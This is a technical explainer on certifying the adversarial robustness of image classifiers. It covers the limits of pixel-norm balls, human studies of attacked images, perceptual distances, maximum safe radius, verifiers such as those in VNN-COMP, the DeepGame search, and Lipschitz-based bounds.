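| ℓ0 | at least 3,010 values | 3,072 values |
| ℓ2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 |
| ℓ∞ | at least 0.87 | 1 |

The ℓ∞ distance between the image and its shifted copy is about 28 times the common limit of 8/255, because norms compare the two images pixel by pixel. If a bright edge moves by one pixel, the pixels on both sides of it can change almost completely.

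Lighting causes a similar problem. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph rises by 0.1, a person sees a slightly brighter image, but the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, more than three times 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif, Bauer and Reiter's finding that noise of about the same ℓ∞ size, 25/255 or 0.098, can reliably make people mislabel CIFAR-10 images.

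A guaranteed radius of 8/255 therefore provides no protection against a small rotation or a change of exposure. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks made robust to ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The rotated photographs show that it is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, they ran three online studies, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images, all of the same kind: unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered by the same distance to fool people as well. No participant saw two versions of the same image, so nobody could guess the answer by comparing them. In the ℓ0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels (roughly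 31 of 784) reduced human accuracy to 3%.

Sharif and colleagues point out that this does not make earlier adversarial examples invalid. An attack that stops as soon as the network fails may leave the image looking much the same, even if other images at that distance look completely different. The problem affects a safe radius more, because a safe radius covers every image in the ball, not just the ones an attack finds.

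Even unedited images in a large enough norm ball can look different from the image at its center. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Xu and colleagues searched ℓ2 balls of radius 8 around MNIST digits, and balls of that size can include real digits of another class. They used these balls to calculate smaller radii, so they were not claiming that the whole ball was safe.

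### Why changing the radius does not help

The two problems pull in opposite directions: one calls for a smaller ball and the other for a larger one. Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Take an image x and two others:

- x₂ is the nearest image that people put in a different class, at distance ε*(x).
- x₁ is an image that people put in the same class as x, but it is further away than x₂. It might be the same digit, shifted by a few pixels.

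A network whose label is constant only within a ball smaller than ε*(x) may still misclassify x₁. Any ball large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂, so a network whose label is constant on that ball must misclassify x₂.

In a natural photograph, a change that replaces the main object can have a smaller ℓ2 size than one that is almost invisible. Jacobsen and colleagues alter a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Replacing the tennis ball with a strawberry has an ℓ2 size of 23.2, while an almost invisible alteration has a size of 24.3. If the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, a change of 24.3 spread evenly over its 150,528 colour values shifts each by about 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The strawberry requires much larger shifts, but only in a small part of the picture. An ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that includes the almost invisible alteration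 therefore also includes the strawberry. The same problem will arise in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

A network with a small safe ball around x has no guarantee at x₁, but it could in principle classify both x₁ and x₂ correctly, as people do. The argument only rules out achieving this by enlarging a norm ball in which the label has to stay constant. It also gives no reason to distrust a small radius. As long as the ball is smaller than ε*(x), people see no other class inside it, so a guarantee for that ball is useful, though limited.

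Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than other pairs. A radius suitable for one digit may therefore be too large for another, which is a problem for benchmarks that apply the same radius to every image.

### How people respond to attacked photographs

MNIST is unusual because researchers have trained networks with very large safe radii on it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear in other vision tasks once networks became robust enough. A 2024 study suggests that this had begun to happen on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

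Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks to resist attacks, varying the networks' size and the amount of artificially generated training data. Their best network correctly labelled 93.68% of ordinary test photographs. After AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had altered the photographs, it correctly labelled 73.71%, about three percentage points more than the previous record. The researchers fitted curves to their results to predict what larger networks and more data could achieve. Predicted accuracy under attack levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data.

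One possible explanation was that some of the attacked photographs no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked photographs that their network had misclassified. The people labelled the attacked versions first, then the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, and at least 21% lower for each person.

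If people would have labelled the other 7,371 photographs correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. But this estimate is based on images designed to fool a particular network. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further, as the hand-drawn MNIST digits did.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the photographs as invalid. They kept a photograph as valid if at least two of the four raters, counting GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The invalid photographs fall into two groups, which the earlier grid of labels treats differently:

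- About 39% were deceptive: most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The person and the network have both moved to the same new label, so the grid shows no error.
- The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object of the original class. If a person would decline to label such an image and the network confidently labels it anyway, the grid shows an adversarial example.

A standard benchmark counts both groups as network failures because it compares the network's answer with the original label. Excluding the invalid photographs raises the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

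The 727 photographs make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If the classification is right, the premise fails for at least that share of test photographs at a radius of 8/255, even though nobody was trying to fool people. The human evidence is thin, though. All three raters belonged to the research team, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The attack also didn't cause all of the raters' mistakes. The overall figure of 90.46% implies that they labelled about 64% of the attacked photographs correctly. If their accuracy on the originals was about 25% higher, they must have misread more than a tenth of those too, perhaps because CIFAR-10 photographs are so small. The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit for networks may therefore be partly a coincidence.

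Other experiments support the finding that attacks on networks can affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Elsayed and colleagues (2018) and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), among others, who misled people with altered images of higher resolution than CIFAR-10. Images designed to fool ordinary networks misled Elsayed and colleagues' participants only when they had limited time to look, and Sharif and colleagues note that those changes were larger than the ones attackers commonly use. An oracle based on unhurried judgement may not suit every application, since drivers, for example, often have only a moment to look.

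According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small ℓ2 changes to detailed photographs fooled people more easily if the attacked network had been trained to be robust. This fits the invalid CIFAR-10 photographs, which also came from an attack on a robust network. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with a faint pattern that means nothing to people. Once training has made a network resist such patterns, an attack may have to change the features that people use to recognize the image.

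For benchmarks, Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images and designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Removing invalid images is easy once people have labelled the images, but this does not correct a guaranteed radius, because the guarantee covers every image in the ball and people can look at only a few.

### Distances based on human perception

The main reply to these problems is to keep the ball but replace the pixel norm with a distance closer to human perception. Brau and colleagues' definitions of robustness and Lipschitz constants allow this, since they apply to any distance between inputs, not just to norms. With a good perceptual distance, a slightly rotated photograph of a dog would be close to the original, and the strawberry would be far from the tennis ball. A safe ball would then include more of the changes that people ignore and fewer of those that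 alter the label.

The best-known distance of this kind is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). As appliedAI, a German AI organisation, explains in a review of such measures, LPIPS feeds both images into a network that has already learned to classify photographs and compares the numbers inside it:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l,h,w − y⁰_l,h,w)‖₂²

Here l runs over several layers of the network. Each layer has a grid of H_l by W_l positions, and y and y⁰ are the lists of numbers that the two images produce at position (h, w), after rescaling. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each difference by its own weight from the list w_l. LPIPS sums the squared weighted differences at each position, averages these sums over the positions, and adds the averages for all the layers.

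The weights in LPIPS are fitted to human choices. People see an original image and two distorted copies and choose the copy that looks closer to the original. In a separate test, LPIPS agreed with people more often than the ℓ2 distance or older perceptual measures did. No measure can agree with every choice, because people disagree with each other. If 80% prefer one copy, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time.

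These distances measure similarity, but similar inputs can have different labels. A 3 and an 8 can differ by two short strokes, while two people's handwritten 4s may look quite different. A distance that closely matches people's judgements of similarity can therefore still put the 8 closer to the 3 than one 4 is to the other.

LPIPS is also affected by the weakness of the network inside it. appliedAI attacked an image classifier from the VGG family with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05, which made it misclassify 99% of the photographs. They then added the same changes to other, randomly chosen photographs. The results looked similar, but the classifier misclassified only about 7% of them. LPIPS with a VGG network inside it tended to rate the successful attacks as further from their originals, though a measure of only what people see should have rated the two sets about equally far.

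The difference almost disappeared when LPIPS used a different network, AlexNet. It returned with another kind of attack, which limits how far brightness moves across the image instead of how much each pixel changes. appliedAI concede that the comparison is imperfect because a change may be easier to notice on a photograph it was not designed for, and they conclude that comparing attacks still requires human surveys.

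An attack could therefore push an image out of an LPIPS ball, and so outside the safe-radius guarantee, without making it look any different. E-LPIPS, a later version, applies random transformations to both images and averages the results, which is meant to make the distance harder to manipulate. According to appliedAI, its developers claim that it is more robust and predicts human choices equally well.

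Provably Lipschitz perceptual distances, such as LipSim, offer a firmer solution. Suppose that φ turns an image into a list of features, and the perceptual distance is the ℓ2 distance between two such lists. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of K, then

‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖x − x̂‖₂

With K = 1, a pixel change of ℓ2 size 0.5 can increase the perceptual distance by at most 0.5. The pixel ball of radius 0.5 therefore lies inside the perceptual ball of radius 0.5, so a guarantee for the perceptual ball also covers the pixel ball.

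The inequality prevents small pixel changes from producing large perceptual distances, but it does not prevent images that look completely different from having a small perceptual distance. For example, a function φ that gives every image the same features satisfies the inequality with K = 0 and puts a cat at distance 0 from a truck. Less extreme errors of this kind would let invariant examples back into the ball. Only comparisons with human judgements can show how common these errors are, and those comparisons cover a limited number of images, so they cannot check every image in the ball that a guarantee covers.

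Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this mistake completely is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance for handwritten digits could store one example of each digit and correctly label any new digit by copying the label of the closest example.

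## The maximum safe radius

If people would give every image in a norm ball the same label, it only remains to check whether the network does too. The maximum safe radius is the distance at which this check first fails. For an input x with label l(x), it is the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

r(x) = min { ‖x − x̂‖ : l(x̂) ≠ l(x) }

Here l(x) is simply the highest-scoring class, without the label 0 for close calls.

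In the toy network, a move to the left from t = 0 never changes the label. On the way to the right, A still leads B by 1 at t = 1. Its lead is 5 − 4t after that, which reaches zero at t = 1.25, so the maximum safe radius at t = 0 is 1.25. (Strictly, the scores tie at 1.25 and B wins only just beyond it.)

Other starting points have other radii:

| Starting point | Label | Margin | Maximum safe radius |
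|---|---|---|---|
| t = −3 | A | 2 | 4.25 |
| t = 0 | A | 2 | 1.25 |
| t = 1 | A | 1 | 0.25 |
| t = 2 | B | 3 | 0.75 |

The margin alone does not determine the radius. The inputs t = −3 and t = 0 have the same margin but very different radii. The input t = 2 has the largest margin in the table but the second-smallest radius, because the scores change quickly near this input.

### Any other label, or one in particular

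The definition above is untargeted, which means that a change to any other class counts. The targeted version measures the distance to the nearest input with one chosen label c:

r_c(x) = min { ‖x − x̂‖ : l(x̂) = c }

Suppose a photograph of a cat is 0.4 away from the nearest image that the network labels "dog", 0.9 from the nearest "horse" and 1.3 from the nearest "truck". If there are no other classes, the untargeted radius is the smallest of these targeted radii, 0.4.

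Targeted radii are useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. A car that mistakes a red light for a green one may drive into crossing traffic, while the opposite mistake usually just causes a delay. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, which introduces the tool DeepGame, reports a targeted test on the network that won the Nexar challenge, a contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. The network was more than 90% accurate. The researchers took 500 images that it did not already label "green" and searched for small changes that would make it do so. They succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ0 change of 3.23 in images of 37,632 numbers each.

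The same researchers cap the maximum safe radius. They consider only inputs within a search radius d, and if none of these has the target label, they set the maximum safe radius to a value just above d. One reason for the cap is that there may be no input with the target label at all. If t could only range from 0 to 1, for example, the toy network would label every input A, and there would be no distance to report. The cap also keeps the search finite, since it can abandon any path that leaves the ball of radius d.

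A capped value means only that the true radius is larger than the cap, d. For example, with d = 1, the toy network's radius at t = 0 comes out as "just above 1".

### Bounds from above and below

When a search finds an input with a different label, the attack distance is the distance to that input. If a search on the toy network starts at t = 0 and stops at t = 1.6, where the label is B, the attack distance is 1.6, so the maximum safe radius is at most 1.6.

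A certified radius is a limit from below: a distance within which someone has proved that the label stays the same. In the toy network, A's lead starts at 2 and never falls by more than 4 per unit of t, so the label cannot change within 2/4 = 0.5. The two numbers enclose the true radius:

certified radius ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ attack distance

0.5 ≤ 1.25 ≤ 1.6

A better search could lower the upper bound towards 1.25, and a better proof could raise the lower bound. Neither bound can pass 1.25, the true distance to the decision boundary, which is why Brau and colleagues describe that distance as the largest possible certificate.

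A failed search proves nothing, and even a successful one may be far from the best. The DeepGame researchers ran six attack tools on the same two networks, with a ten-minute time limit, and counted how many pixels each tool had to change on average:

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 2.86 |
| CW | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 2.62 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 3.52 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 9.19 |
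| JSMA | 33.86 | 19.61 |

Using JSMA alone would give an estimate of about 34 pixels to change the label of a typical MNIST digit, when six are enough. The ranking also depends on the dataset, since L0-TRE came third on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10. Even the lowest number in each column is only an upper bound on the average radius.

An upper bound on a targeted radius is also an upper bound on the untargeted radius, but a lower bound may not carry over. If an attack makes the classifier label the cat a "truck" at a distance of 1.3, the untargeted radius is at most 1.3. But proving that no image within that distance is classified as "truck" does not prove that the untargeted radius is at least 1.3, because one could still be classified as "dog".

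### A stable answer can be wrong

The definition of r(x) does not use the correct label. The toy network has a radius of 4.25 at t = −3, and it would have the same radius if the correct label there were B. A classifier that labels every input "cat" has an infinite radius at every input.

To certify that a classifier's answer is correct, one would need the true label when the classifier is used, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to this. One therefore cannot tell from a large radius whether the answer is correct.

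According to *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, some tools count a misclassified test image as an adversarial example of itself, at distance 0, and others do not. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "truck", and the nearest image with any other label is at distance 2. The photograph's radius is 0 under the first convention but 2 under the definition of r(x) above. To keep its comparison of attack tools fair, the paper uses only images that the network classified correctly.

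### Computing the radius exactly

For a linear classifier, the radius has a simple formula because the decision boundary is flat. A ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat pieces, and finding the nearest one is difficult.

One way to estimate the maximum safe radius is to use a verifier, which Brau and colleagues define as a program that takes a network, an input and a distance, and either proves that the label is constant within that distance or returns "unknown". A verifier is complete if it always produces a counterexample when the label changes within that distance.

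Each run of a verifier settles one distance, so finding the radius takes several runs. The usual procedure is bisection: start with an interval that contains the radius, check its midpoint, and keep the half that still contains the radius. For the toy network at t = 0, with a starting interval from 0 to 3, it goes like this:

| Distance checked | Result | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | label changes | 0 and 1.5 |
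| 0.75 | label constant | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 1.125 | label constant | 1.125 and 1.5 |
| 1.3125 | label changes | 1.125 and 1.3125 |
| 1.21875 | label constant | 1.21875 and 1.3125 |

Each check halves the interval, so twelve checks would determine the radius to within 0.001. Counterexamples can speed this up. If the check at 1.5 returns the input t = 1.4, the upper end can drop to 1.4.

Mixed-integer programming, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) applied to neural networks, can find the radius without bisection. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. A network's weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose that a hidden unit computes h = max(0, z), and that z must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. We can describe the unit with a switch, a,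 which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U·a

h ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, and since h ≥ z as well, h = z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The switch therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly.

The solver then looks for the smallest distance at which another class catches up with the original one. The toy network has two hidden units and so four settings of the switches:

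| Units switched on | Where this happens | B catches up if | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | t ≤ 0 | 2 ≤ 0 | impossible |
| h1 only | t from 0 to 1 | 2 − t ≤ 0 | impossible |
| h2 only | nowhere | – | impossible |
| both | t ≥ 1 | 5 − 4t ≤ 0 | 1.25 |

With more than two classes, solving this once for each rival class gives the targeted radii, and the smallest is the untargeted radius. The constraints stay linear for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but the ℓ2 norm requires a quadratic term.

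A good solver can skip some settings. If t stays within 0.5 of 0, the input to the second hidden unit, t − 1, never rises above −0.5, so that unit is always off and needs no switch. Small balls are easier to verify than large ones because fewer units can change between on and off inside them.

### Why the problem is hard

Two hidden units have four on-off settings, but 300 have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can skip most of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues (2017) that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

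The proof links verification to a classic NP-complete problem in logic. Given statements that can each be true or false, and conditions such as "p or q or not r", the problem is to decide whether any combination of true and false values meets all the conditions.

A ReLU network can encode this problem. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − max(0, r − p − q)

is then 0 if p and q are false and r is true, which is the only way to break the condition, and 1 otherwise. The inputs could also take values in between, such as 0.3. To deal with these, we add |p − 0.5| to the total for each input p, which takes two ReLUs and reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when p is 0 or 1. With m conditions and n inputs, the total reaches m + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds.

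The network's label changes when the total reaches m + n/2, and the starting input has every value set to 0.5. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around this input contains an input with a different label exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve such logic problems quickly.

NP-completeness describes only the worst case. People don't train image classifiers to encode logic problems, and verifiers can settle many questions about real networks.

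### What verifiers can handle now

The method that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017 scaled to networks with about 300 ReLUs, according to *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The problems that researchers now set for verifiers are far larger. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round of an annual contest, which had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A typical property is that the label stays constant within a given distance of one image. The networks varied widely in size:

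| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision detection) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table gives the sizes of the networks in the contest, and a tool may fail on many of the problems it attempts. The table supports the claim that image networks with a few million parameters are now standard test cases, but it does not show that anyone can routinely verify a network the size of VGG-16, which accounted for only 18 problems. The number of parameters is also a rough guide to difficulty. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and a verifier can cut such a small input space into pieces.

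The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, first calculates quick bounds on how far the scores could move by replacing each ReLU with linear upper and lower limits. If these bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming.

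Some tools in the contest are not complete. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries an attack and then the quick calculation, and returns "unknown" if neither works. SobolBox tests a sample of inputs, and its developer calls its "safe" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

Solving one verification problem shows only whether the maximum safe radius is above or below a chosen distance. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had a time limit of 5.6 hours for 200 problems, or about 100 seconds each. At that rate, narrowing down the radius with twelve rounds of bisection could take 20 minutes per image, and any check that ran out of time would leave part of the interval undecided.

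Rounding also limits the precision of the result. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so an input very close to the decision boundary can get different labels from different software. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and they run the network on it using a fixed software version. If the output misses the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

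### Replacing the ball with a grid

DeepGame, the tool in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, needs little information about the network's internals. It replaces the infinitely many inputs in a ball with a grid of points spaced τ apart in each dimension, and searches for the nearest grid point with a different label. The distance to this point, r_grid, is an attack distance, so it cannot be smaller than the true radius.

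To limit the error in the other direction, the method needs a Lipschitz constant for each class, which caps how fast that class's probability can change. The researchers assume the user already has these constants. The constants need not be tight, but they must be large enough to be valid.

Every input in the ball lies within a distance δ of some grid point, where

δ = ½ · (n·τ^p)^(1/p)

for n inputs and the ℓp norm. This comes to nτ/2 for ℓ1, √n·τ/2 for ℓ2 and τ/2 for ℓ∞. Suppose that the margin at each grid point is at least δ times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the top class and any rival. The label then cannot change within δ of any grid point, and

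r_grid − δ ≤ r(x) ≤ r_grid

This condition is hard to meet near a decision boundary, where margins shrink to zero. The toy network illustrates this difficulty, with scores in place of probabilities. A's score changes by at most 4 per unit of t and B's score is constant, so every grid point needs a margin of at least 4δ, which equals 2τ.

| Spacing τ | Margin needed | Smallest margin on the grid | r_grid | Range for the radius |
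|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.25 to 1.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.28 | 1.26 to 1.28 |

With spacings of 0.2 and 0.04, the condition fails and the range misses the true radius of 1.25. The condition holds for 0.5 and 0.1 only because the boundary happens to lie exactly halfway between two grid points. Refining the grid does not reliably help, because a finer grid requires smaller margins but also places points closer to the boundary, where the margins are smaller.

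A safer method uses the same information to give each grid point its own safe distance, which is its margin divided by the sum of the Lipschitz constants, and counts only the part of the ball that these distances cover. With a spacing of 0.2, the last point labelled A is t = 1.2, where the margin is 0.2 and the safe distance is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The proven region then ends at 1.25, which is the correct answer.

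The error δ also depends on the norm. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and a spacing of 0.1, δ is 0.05 in ℓ∞, 1.4 in ℓ2 and 39.2 in ℓ1. With eleven possible values per pixel, the full grid has 11^784 points, or about 10^816, so no computer could check them all.

### The search as a game

DeepGame therefore explores the grid selectively, through a two-player game. It first divides the pixels into groups, called features, for example by how strongly they affect the network's output. Player I chooses a feature, and Player II moves one value in it up or down by τ. They take turns until the label changes or the image leaves the ball. The players cooperate to find the shortest distance to a new label.

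Two algorithms then bound the radius, one from above and one from below. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many partly random games and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. The distance to that example is an upper bound, which can only fall as the search continues. A* search starts from the original image. For each altered image, it adds the distance already covered to the further distance that the Lipschitz constants guarantee to be safe, and it explores the image with the lowest total next. The lower bound rises once the search has ruled out every image up to a certain depth. The user can stop at any time and keep the current bounds.

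On one MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound fell to an ℓ2 distance of 2.84, while the lower bound reached only 0.012, smaller by a factor of more than 230. The researchers call the image absolutely safe within 0.012, but their A* search bounds r_grid, and by their own theorem they must subtract δ to get a lower bound on the true radius. For 784 pixels in ℓ2, δ is 14τ, where τ is the grid spacing, so that lower bound is positive only if τ was below about 0.0009.

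Each round of Monte Carlo tree search took minutes, and the A* rounds lengthened from minutes to hours as the tree grew. When the researchers fixed the number of rounds and let more of the image's ten features change, the gap between the bounds widened.

If Player I instead tries to keep the label from changing, the game measures feature robustness, which is how hard it is to change the label through the most resistant feature. Suppose, in a simplified version with one feature at a time, that changing a photograph's label takes three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. The feature robustness is 5, but the maximum safe radius may be only 2, because an attacker who can combine pixels from different features may need fewer of them. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, three rounds lowered the upper bound on feature robustness from 2.38 to 1.75 in ℓ2.

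### Videos

*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) extends the maximum safe radius to an average over a whole dataset and to videos. The work on videos first appeared in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), which applied the game to a network that recognises human activities. Wu and Kwiatkowska measured distance by optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel from one frame to the next. Player I chooses the flow between two frames, and Player II changes it.

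Very slight changes to the flow made the network classify a long jump, which it had recognised with 100% confidence, as floor gymnastics with 86% confidence. For a video of a hammer throw, the upper bound on the ℓ2 radius was 5,670.31 after 20 rounds, about 107 times the lower bound of 52.95 after 1,000 rounds. These bounds are not comparable with those for images, because they measure changes in motion summed over many frames.

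Wu and Kwiatkowska observe that brightening a frame hardly affects its optical flow, so a video's brightness can change a great deal while its flow distance stays close to 0. They calculated a separate lower bound for brightness changes, using the distance between the videos themselves, and it reached 548.68 after ten rounds.

The guarantee for flows is also incomplete. The Lipschitz constants limit how fast the network's output changes as the video changes, but the grid consists of flows. Choosing a valid spacing therefore requires knowing how much a video can change when its flow moves by one grid step. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that this amount depends on the method used to extract the flow, but they do not derive it.

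## Lipschitz constants and the radius they guarantee

The toy network's certified radius of 0.5 at t = 0 is the margin, 2, divided by the fastest rate at which A's lead falls anywhere, 4. The true radius is 1.25. Much of the difference disappears if the limit on the rate has to hold only for inputs near t = 0.

### Three rates of change

Let g be any function that turns an input into a single number, such as A's lead over B. The rate of change between two inputs y and z is

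|g(y) − g(z)| / ‖y − z‖

A Lipschitz constant is the largest rate of this kind, and the three versions differ only in which pairs of inputs they compare:

- The global constant compares any two inputs.
- The local constant compares any two inputs inside the ball of radius d around x. The distance d is the search radius.
- The Lipschitzian metric, which Xu and colleagues write as Q, compares the centre x with any other input in the ball.

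Every pair that counts towards Q also counts towards the local constant, and every pair that counts towards the local constant also counts towards the global one. Therefore

Q ≤ local constant ≤ global constant

With d = 2, the toy network's local and global constants are both 4, but Q is 2.5. A's lead falls from 1 to −3 between t = 1 and t = 2, a rate of 4. Measured from the centre, it falls from 2 to −3 over a distance of 2, a rate of 2.5, because this average includes the gentler stretch between t = 0 and t = 1.

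Many papers use "Lipschitz constant" for any upper bound on how fast a function changes. In that sense, 10 is also a Lipschitz constant of the toy network's lead, though it guarantees a smaller radius than 4 does.

### Slopes, norms and kinks

Comparing all pairs of inputs is impractical, but for the local and global constants there is a shortcut through the gradient, the list of slopes of g with respect to each input number. If g has a gradient everywhere in the ball, then

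local constant = max over y in the ball of ‖∇g(y)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm that measures distances between inputs, and q is its partner, or dual norm. The dual norm of a gradient is the largest increase in g, per unit of distance, that a small step can achieve. Suppose that g has the gradient (3, −4), so that it rises by 3 per unit of the first input and falls by 4 per unit of the second:

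| Norm for distances | Best step of size 1 | Increase in g | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | second input down by 1 | 4 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 | first up by 0.6, second down by 0.8 | 5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | first up by 1, second down by 1 | 7 | ℓ1 |

The steepest slope in the ball determines the local Lipschitz constant because a straight line joins any two inputs in the ball. If no point on that line is steeper than K, the output changes along it by at most K times its length. The line has to stay inside the set of inputs, so the set must be convex, a condition that Luo and colleagues state explicitly. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, state their version for any open set, which is too general. For example, a function that is 0 up to t = 0, climbs to 1 at t = 1 and stays there has zero slope outside the interval from 0 to 1. If the set leaves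 out that interval, the steepest slope in the set is 0, yet the outputs at two inputs on either side can differ by 1 over a distance of barely more than 1. The formula holds for norm balls and for the part of a ball with valid pixel values, because both are convex.

ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, the inputs where a hidden unit switches on or off. At t = 1, the toy network's lead has a slope of −1 on one side and −4 on the other. The Clarke generalised gradient gives each kink a set containing the slopes of the neighbouring pieces and everything in between, so at t = 1 it runs from −4 to −1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the local constant is the largest dual norm of any element in these sets, and they extend the result to functions with several outputs.

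The kinks do not raise the local constant. The norm of a mixture of slopes is never larger than the largest norm among the slopes being mixed, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out, the maximum already occurs at nearby points without kinks. For a ReLU network, the local constant is therefore the steepest slope among the linear pieces that the ball enters. A piece that only touches the ball's edge does not count. With d = 1, the toy network's ball ends where the slope of −4 begins, so its local constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis avoid confusion by using open sets, which exclude their edges.

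Software can still get a kink wrong. Jordan and Dimakis write the function that returns its input unchanged as

I(x) = 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, so it drops both ReLU terms at x = 0 and returns a slope of 2. The error occurs because two ReLUs switch at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis show that almost every choice of weights avoids such coincidences, and that standard software then always returns a slope from the correct set.

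Q has no formula in terms of the steepest slope, because it depends on the average slope between the centre and each other input.

### From a slope to a safe distance

Let c be the network's label at x, and let g_j be the lead of c over a rival class j. Suppose that K_j is at least as large as the value of Q for this lead in the ball of radius d. For any input x̂ in the ball,

g_j(x̂) ≥ g_j(x) − |g_j(x) − g_j(x̂)|

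because the lead cannot fall by more than it changes. The definition of Q limits the change, so

g_j(x̂) ≥ g_j(x) − K_j · ‖x − x̂‖

The right-hand side is positive as long as

‖x − x̂‖ < g_j(x) / K_j

Within that distance, class j cannot catch up. The second line holds only inside the ball, so the conclusion also stops at distance d. Applying the argument to every rival and keeping the smallest distance gives

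r(x) ≥ min { d, g_j(x)/K_j for every rival j }

Since Q is the smallest of the three constants, the local or global constant can replace it, but the resulting radius is smaller. With a global constant, the limit d disappears because the second line then holds everywhere.

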